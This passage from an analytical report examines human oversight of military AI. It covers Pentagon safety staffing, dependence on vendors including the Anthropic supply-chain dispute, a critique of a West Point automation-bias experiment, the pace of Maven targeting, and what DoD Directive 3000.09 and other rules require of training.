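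The office has a more serious problem with its safety staff. Its Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to build trust through testing and monitoring, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganisation. A council that the services use to share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials in four organisations said they had difficulties in that period that collaboration would have helped with. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. Lack of money can hardly explain the seven empty posts, since the administration asked for $58.5 billion for AI-related investment in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

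These figures come from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026. GAO also asked ten military organisations about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirement for their project matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after it entered service. Ten projects cannot represent the 378 AI use cases that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026.

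### What only the vendor knows

Dependence on vendors is the feature of military AI with the least precedent. The navy has always bought machinery from private firms, and the army electricians of 1914 used commercial equipment. But an engineer could open a dynamo and see how it worked, and Rickover's headquarters controlled the design of its reactors. The maker of a commercial language model knows what data the model was trained on, which tests it failed, and what has changed since the last version, but the customer may know none of this. In GAO's survey, an Air Force respondent complained that industry partners' models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

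Better buying could reduce the gap. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged federal agencies to collect the lessons of their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. The Congressional Research Service adds that heavy reliance on contractors could leave the armed forces with too little knowledge of their own. A service with few experts relies on the vendor's account of its product, and so learns little that would help it question the next product.

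A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, turned this dependence into a legal question. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued, among other things, that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused any restrictions, arguing that the armed forces already obey the law and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations they may carry out. The January 2026 strategy made this general policy by calling for models without vendor usage limits that might restrict lawful military uses.

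The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a company's products from defence work. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

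Each side has a good point about expertise. A vendor can change how a model behaves in ways the customer may not detect, and a commander cannot plan an operation around software if its maker might object. But replacing Anthropic with a more willing supplier does not remove that concern, which applies to every company whose models the military cannot inspect. Anthropic probably knew more than any officer about where Claude was unreliable. Manufacturers routinely tell customers the limits of their products, and an air force that ignored an aircraft's maximum speed would be reckless. But setting limits on surveillance is a political judgment as well as a technical one, and elected governments have a stronger claim than a company to make it.

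To reject a vendor's warnings about reliability, the military needs people who can check them. Much of that work would fall to the test office and the Responsible AI Division, both short of staff, and to 49B officers, whose first group is only now completing its training.

### Britain, China and Ukraine

Britain's plans resemble the American ones. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy promised a head of the AI profession to draw up a skills framework, and expected senior leaders to gain a basic understanding of AI. In 2024 the ministry told its organisations to make named senior people responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI. The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded in January 2025 that the ministry's practice lagged behind its rhetoric. Britain has thus been clearer than the Pentagon about who is responsible for AI, but has had similar trouble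 carrying out its plans to train people.

China has relied more on new institutions. Its National University of Defense Technology set up a college of intelligence science in a 2017 reorganisation. In 2024 the armed forces created an Information Support Force to run their networks, and in 2025 the defence ministry announced an engineering university for the force. Official announcements describe such schools but reveal little about how well their graduates perform, and China has not fought a major war since 1979.

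Chinese military newspapers have also complained for years that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make operational decisions. Many Chinese military writers hope AI will help make up for this. But commanders who need AI because their judgment is poor may also be the least likely to notice its errors, so China may need broad AI literacy among its officers even more than the United States does.

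Ukraine has had to learn in combat. In 2024 it created the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones, while ordinary brigades kept their own drone units, so practical skill extends well beyond the specialist branch. The government's Brave1 programme, which began in 2023, connects developers with units that test their products, and crews can often report a fault to the engineers within days. This contact makes misunderstandings like the one over Patriot's clock in 1991 less likely.

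Ukraine's experience offers limited lessons about supervising autonomous machines, because people still fly most of its drones. AI mainly helps guide them over the last stretch of flight, when jamming cuts the radio link. Despite its crews' skill, Ukraine also still depends on vendors. The army has relied heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, and Ukrainians were still looking for ways to avoid depending on it in late 2026.

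## Does training keep human judgment in charge of machine advice?

Courses like the Marine Corps' Basic AI assume that people who know a machine can be wrong will overrule it when it is. Researchers have seldom tested this on military personnel. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets an aircraft identification task and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education.

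### Wrong advice at West Point

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures with immediate feedback, then classified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. The harder pictures hid one feature completely.

After participants answered, an adviser gave its own opinion, except in about one round in nine. The researchers varied at random whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing" or was still in training, and whether it was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

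Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier pictures, where participants could see everything they needed. They counted switching to the AI's wrong answer as automation bias, and cadets did this in 3.9 per cent of rounds, against 9.0 per cent for civilians. They counted failing to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion, which was about as common among cadets (44.4 per cent) as civilians (45.1 per cent).

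These percentages seem to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and an AI should have advised them in four-ninths of those, or about 524, which is close to the 516 the paper reports. But the advice was wrong in only about half of the advised rounds. In those, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent. The paper's own regression, which uses only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups, gives 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

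The same calculation undermines the finding on algorithm aversion. Cadets left their answer unchanged in 229 of roughly 258 rounds with correct advice, or nearly nine in ten. Most had probably given the right answer already, so the unchanged answers don't show that they rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cadets resisted wrong advice, but it provides almost no evidence of how readily they accepted good advice.

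### Knowledge of AI or knowledge of aircraft

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in training, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The matched civilians hardly distinguished between tested advisers and those still in training. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that West Point teaches cadets to match their trust to a system's reliability.

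The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. A civilian who could not tell the aircraft apart had a good reason to defer to an extensively tested adviser, so "automation bias" is a harsh term for that choice.

However, once the researchers controlled for other differences, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. Neither did an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, on which cadets averaged 0.41 and civilians 0.25. The only measured predictor was being a cadet, which could reflect selective admission, military training or the extra course credit that cadets earned for taking part. Five practice pictures also give only a crude measure of skill, so the regression does not rule out skill as the cause.

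Cadets also switched answers little more than half as often as civilians, whatever the advice. People who rarely change their answers are less likely to be misled by bad advice, but also less likely to be corrected by good advice. The cadets' response to the adviser's record suggests that stubbornness does not fully explain their behavior.

The groups are also hard to compare because the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap does not matter because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. But such knowledge can affect how people judge a machine's advice. By 2025 many cadets had probably watched a chatbot give a confident wrong answer, which few people could have done in early 2022. The experiment also measured only mistakes that followed from bad advice. It did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives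 no warning, and a missed attack can do as much harm as a wrong shot.

A better test would randomly assign cadets to an AI course, extra practice with aircraft, both or neither, then give them all the same wrong advice. Until someone runs such a test, an armed force that wants operators to catch a machine's mistakes should train them in the task itself as well as in using the machine. Hawley reached a similar conclusion about Patriot crews.

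The civilians came from an earlier and much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China and Russia. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the best informed. If that holds in the armed forces, a 45-minute course could take some marines from being wary of AI to relying on it too much. But the study included few well-informed people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered its questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

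Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has asked military personnel about their attitudes to AI, in some studies with Robert Sparrow. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work found that military personnel trusted AI in theory but held a "conservative understanding" of how to use and oversee it. The West Point cadets had similar attitudes. They found AI more exciting than the civilians did, but on balance they disagreed that it was more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed.

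Officers who express caution about AI in a survey may still defer to it when they use it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that commanders may accept faulty advice from an AI planner. It also notes that a system trained on many landscapes but field-tested only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics. Operators therefore need to know where a system has been tested, as well as that it can fail.

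### Maven and the time to disagree

The cadets were free to disagree with the AI. Nobody ordered them to follow it or demanded a certain number of answers an hour. In a headquarters, orders, quotas or the pace of operations can determine in advance whether staff follow the AI's advice. A person still approves every recommendation, but the organisation's procedures have already delegated the decision to the machine. Kahn and colleagues recognise that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, mistakes will follow even when the staff have no bias of their own.

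The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for choosing targets, shows how pace could have this effect. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the system puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target. A user selects the target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. Previously, staff moved the information by hand between eight or nine systems.

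The best-known evidence for Maven comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* reported that about 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the targeting cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* repeated the figure. In Breaking Defense, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, said the team had exceeded the old cell's performance.

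This compares an exercise with the war in Iraq, where the enemy was hiding and shooting back and mistakes killed people. The figure of 20 also excludes the engineers who built and maintain the software. Kahn and colleagues write that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but 100 is the ratio between the sizes of the two staffs, and CSET claimed that the smaller one performed equally well. The exercises show that software can replace much of the clerical work of targeting, but they are weaker evidence about the quality of the decisions.

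American forces then used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. In the first 24 hours it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, although many people worked in parallel and planners may have prepared much of the list in advance. According to CSET, the developers' goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If two of the 20 had to check every decision, each would have 36 seconds.

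CSIS holds that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment. That depends on how commanders use the time it saves. Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Suppose each target took 100 minutes, three of them for analysis, and Maven cuts the collecting from 97 minutes to seven. In the same 100 minutes, the staff can now spend 93 minutes analysing one target, or process ten targets and analyse each for three minutes. A tenfold rise in targets suggests that commanders will often choose the second. The quality of judgment on each target then stays the same, while the staff process ten times as many targets.

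### Errors and who made them

Far less is public about Maven's mistakes than about its speed. In early tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the 18th Airborne Corps' human analysts. Its training data came largely from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since 2024. It reports how many targets American forces struck in Iran, but not how many they got wrong.

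Blame for a particular strike is harder to establish. Investigators would need records, like the navy's data tapes from the *Vincennes*, that show what the software recommended, what else the operator could see and how long the operator had to decide. Without them, it is easy to blame the software for a commander's decision or the operator for a software fault.

Early reports on Israel's operations in Gaza held that Lavender, a system that searches databases for suspected combatants, proposed people as targets and that officers had only seconds to approve each one. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, think this was probably incorrect. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the levels of confidence that its commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the officers had more time than critics supposed, but a senior commander had already decided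 how high Lavender's confidence had to be. Training the officers to spot Lavender's errors would not have changed that decision.

People also make such mistakes without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on experience as a Ranger in Afghanistan, including a 27-hour firefight in August 2009, to argue for human judgment over autonomous weapons. Ramos also concedes in the title that human judgment can fail. A fair test would compare the errors of a staff using Maven with those of a tired staff without it.

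Procedures can also protect human judgment. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, has published five draft unit procedures for AI targeting because formal doctrine had not yet appeared. A headquarters could set a minimum review time for some kinds of target, or send a sample of targets to a second team that cannot see the AI's answer. Both steps would slow the work, so units will probably adopt them only if a senior commander insists.

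### Cheaper prediction and scarcer judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay take a more hopeful view in *Prediction and Judgment*, a 2022 article in the journal *International Security*. They treat AI as a way to lower the cost of prediction, which means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a missile launcher. A decision also requires judgment about what matters and how much. When the price of one thing falls, demand rises for whatever people use with it, as cheaper cars raise demand for petrol. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore conclude that AI will make human judgment more important in war.

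A decision to strike depends on both machine prediction and human judgment. Let p be the probability that a target is genuine, B the benefit of destroying it and C the harm of hitting the wrong thing. Software can estimate p, but the commander must judge B and C, including how much a civilian's life should count. A strike is worthwhile on average only if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that p must exceed C ÷ (B + C). If the commander thinks a mistake is nine times as bad as a success is good, p must exceed 90 per cent. If the commander gives them equal weight, p must exceed 50 per cent.

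When software can make predictions easily, the same rule can govern thousands of cases. If each strike has exactly a 90 per cent chance of hitting the right target, and the software's probabilities are accurate, about 100 in every 1,000 strikes will hit the wrong one. Whoever sets the threshold for striking accepts those errors in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that this judgment matters more than before, but it may belong to a few senior officers and lawyers, leaving the operator who approves each strike with less to decide.

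The argument also depends on AI being used only for prediction, and language models have begun to do more than that. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that they help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. A commander still chooses among the options a model proposes, but may never think of one it left out.

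Armed forces may also run short of good judgment even as it becomes more valuable, because AI may take over the work from which beginners learn, as in cyber operations. Analysts who spent years piecing together reports learned which sources exaggerated and what an ordinary day looked like. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, far fewer junior staff will get that experience, and the army will later have fewer experienced candidates for senior targeting posts.

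### Skills to keep without the machine

In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Reid (2026) proposes that the army draw a "competence line". Leaders would sort tasks into those for machines, those for people and machines together, and those that soldiers must still be able to do without help. Commanders would then train and test their units accordingly. The line is meant to let the army move quickly on AI, as Reid wants, without losing the ability to fight when the systems are wrong or unavailable.

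The third group will be the hardest to preserve, because soldiers must spend time on work that a machine usually does faster. Gas-mask practice faded in peacetime for a similar reason. A staff could keep its skill by planning an occasional exercise with Maven switched off, if the result counts towards the unit's rating. It is also difficult to decide, task by task, which work to leave to machines. A machine could collect reports, for example, but a commander may still need someone who can tell when a report is odd.

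Aviation offers an older example of people learning when to trust a machine over themselves. On 24 September 1929 Lieutenant James Doolittle, an army pilot with a doctorate in aeronautics, took off from Mitchel Field on Long Island, flew a short course and landed with a hood over his cockpit that blocked his view outside. A second pilot sat in front in case of trouble. Doolittle relied on radio signals, a sensitive altimeter and gyroscopic instruments that showed the aircraft's heading and its angle to the horizon.

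Pilots needed such instruments because the inner ear misleads them in cloud. It stops sensing a long, steady turn, and a pilot who then levels the wings feels as if the aircraft is turning the other way. Pilots who trusted that feeling could spiral into the ground.

The flight proved that instruments could do the job, but other pilots still had to learn to use them. When the Air Corps took over the air mail for a few months in 1934, at least twelve airmen died, many of them while flying at night or in bad weather with too little instrument training. The Air Corps then bought its first Link trainers, machines that let pilots practise instrument flying on the ground.

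Instrument pilots also learn to compare instruments with each other so that they notice when a gyroscope fails. They can practise under a hood on a clear day while an instructor looks out of the window and can check every reading immediately. Targeting staff rarely get such a check. They may wait days to learn what a strike hit and may never learn whether a target they rejected was genuine. Instruments also fail in a few familiar ways, whereas an AI model may go wrong on an image that looks ordinary to a person. A trainer for Maven would therefore need old cases with known answers, including many in which the software was wrong.

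Changing suppliers will make that training harder to keep up to date. Maven's language-model functions have run on Anthropic's Claude, and the Pentagon's supply-chain designation required its contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Operators who have learned where one model tends to fail will have to learn where its replacement does.

### What the rules require of training

The Department of Defense sets American policy on autonomous weapons in *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires the department to establish training, doctrine and tactics for each system. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, distinguish the person's actions from the machine's, and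 give clear steps for switching functions on and off. The last two requirements would have helped the Patriot officer whose order to make launchers ready led to a launch in 2003.

The directive's policy section sets no minimum training hours or pass mark, and it does not require a person to approve every shot. Discussing the earlier version, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon cites the directive to support the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop". Officials who misread the directive this way may overestimate how much it protects human judgment.

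The directive also does not apply to cyber operations or to systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire at them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor reports and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon accepted that, the directive's training and testing requirements would clearly apply to the software that has changed targeting most.

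On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

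The memorandum also ordered a national security curriculum on AI within 120 days, to teach staff how to use AI systems under the rules and keep them informed about what the technology can and cannot do. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for ensuring that the use of AI respects civil liberties and the law. Commanders can hardly ensure this without knowing how their staff reach decisions, so the curriculum should cover commanders as well as operators.

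The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched and nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, is wider in scope but not legally binding. Its training clause, which Kahn and colleagues quote, calls on states to ensure that people who use military AI, or approve its use, understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgments that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The clause therefore covers Maven, and it applies to the commander who approves a system as well as the sergeant who operates it. A state could meet the clause by training people well, even if it then assigned them to a headquarters that gave them 36 seconds for each decision.
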